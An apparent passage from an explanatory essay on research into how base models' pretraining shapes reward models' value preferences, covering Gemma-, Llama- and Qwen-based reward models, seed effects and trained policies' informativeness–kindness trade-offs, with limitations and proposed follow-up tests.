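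The 100,000 figure is rough. It comes from one Llama-based and one Gemma-based model for each amount of data, with a fixed random seed and a single prompt, so chance could easily change it. The researchers also used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Updating all the weights might remove more of the base model's influence, or remove it with less data.

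Two cases don't fit the estimate at all. In an extra experiment, a reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did. The gap between it and the Llama-based model didn't narrow during training on the Skywork data, and it remained after 106,000 comparisons from the other source. The communion label fits this model only loosely, though. Its top tokens at the end of training included "Create", "Learning" and "help", so the label describes how it ranked the words in the dictionary, not which answers it scored highest.

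The other exception is the pair of reward models from Ray2333, which still differ strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method, described in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), may explain this. An ordinary reward model loses the output layer that a language model uses to predict text. These models keep it and train on generating text while they learn to score responses, which discourages large changes to their internal representations. One version of the method also explicitly penalises text probabilities that move away from the base model's. The base model's leanings could plausibly survive such training, but nobody has checked by training versions without this regularisation on the same data. It is also unclear from the model cards whether the two reward models were trained on the same data.

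### Is it really pretraining?

The paper's title attributes the value differences to pretraining, but the training experiment varies the whole base model. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B differ in size, architecture, vocabulary and instruction tuning as well as in pretraining data. The best evidence for pretraining is that the pretrained versions already show the difference in their probabilities, though this doesn't rule out a contribution from instruction tuning. In *RewardBench 2*, reward models built on two post-trained versions of the same pretrained Llama model performed differently, so a reward model can also inherit abilities from post-training.

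*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) separates the two stages another way, by swapping instruction data between models, though it studies cognitive biases in language models rather than values in reward models. It tuned OLMo and T5 models on each other's instruction data and found that their patterns of bias still grouped more closely by pretrained model than by instruction data. Llama 2 and Mistral models gave the same result. A similar swap with Gemma and Llama, followed by identical reward training, would test the claim about pretraining directly.

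Even the random seed used in pretraining can affect which responses a reward model prefers. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 models that differed only in their seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They trained five reward models from each on the same preferences. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on data similar to their training data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more often.

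Any Gemma-based reward model can therefore be expected to differ somewhat from any Llama-based one. But chance can't easily explain a difference in the same direction across so many sizes and versions.

The T5 results also suggest why preference training does not close the gap. Annotators compare whole responses, so the data hardly constrain how a reward model scores "freedom" against "love" as a complete answer. Two reward models can fit the data equally well and still disagree about such words, in which case nothing in the data overrides the base model's biases. If so, the base model's influence may be strongest on one-word answers and weaker on ordinary responses, which resemble the training data.

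### Longer answers and trained policies

Preferences between single tokens don't always carry over to longer text, as Yang found for dialect. An auditor could test agency and communion in longer answers by having a rewriter produce two versions of an answer, such as career advice, with one stressing independence and the other relationships. The Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models would then score both versions.

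The results also cover only three families of base model, and newer versions of Llama, Gemma or Qwen may lean differently.

Christian and colleagues argue that the difference will matter for policies because it appears in the highest-scoring tokens, which training reinforces most, but they didn't train any policies to test this. The closest evidence comes from *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), in which Murthy, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama policies on two preference datasets with two training methods. They tested the policies on scenes in which, for instance, someone has to comment on a friend's bad cake. They estimated how much weight each policy put on being informative and on being kind from its choices. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and Qwen policies continued to put more weight on being informative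 than Llama policies did.

As in the reward model experiment, there is an early shift and a lasting difference, but the cause is different. One of the two methods, PPO, trains a policy with a separate reward model. All the PPO runs used ArmoRM, so the lasting differences between those policies must come from their own base models.

The reward model's influence may show in one measure, which describes how much a speaker wants to seem informative (1) rather than kind (0). With PPO, all four combinations of policy and dataset ended near 0.7. With direct preference optimisation, which doesn't use a separate reward model, the Qwen policies ended near 1 and the Llama policies ended lower. The shared reward model may have pulled the PPO policies together, though the two methods differ in other ways.

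A direct test would be to train copies of one policy with Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that had learned from the same preferences, then compare the policies' answers. The test would also need to measure general ability, because a Gemma-based reward model might change a Llama policy's answers just by training it badly. In *RewardBench 2*, PPO worked much less well when the reward model and the policy started from different models, even when both descended from Llama. Developers can avoid that problem by building both from the same base model, but the policy may then get the base model's leanings twice, from its own starting weights and from the reward.
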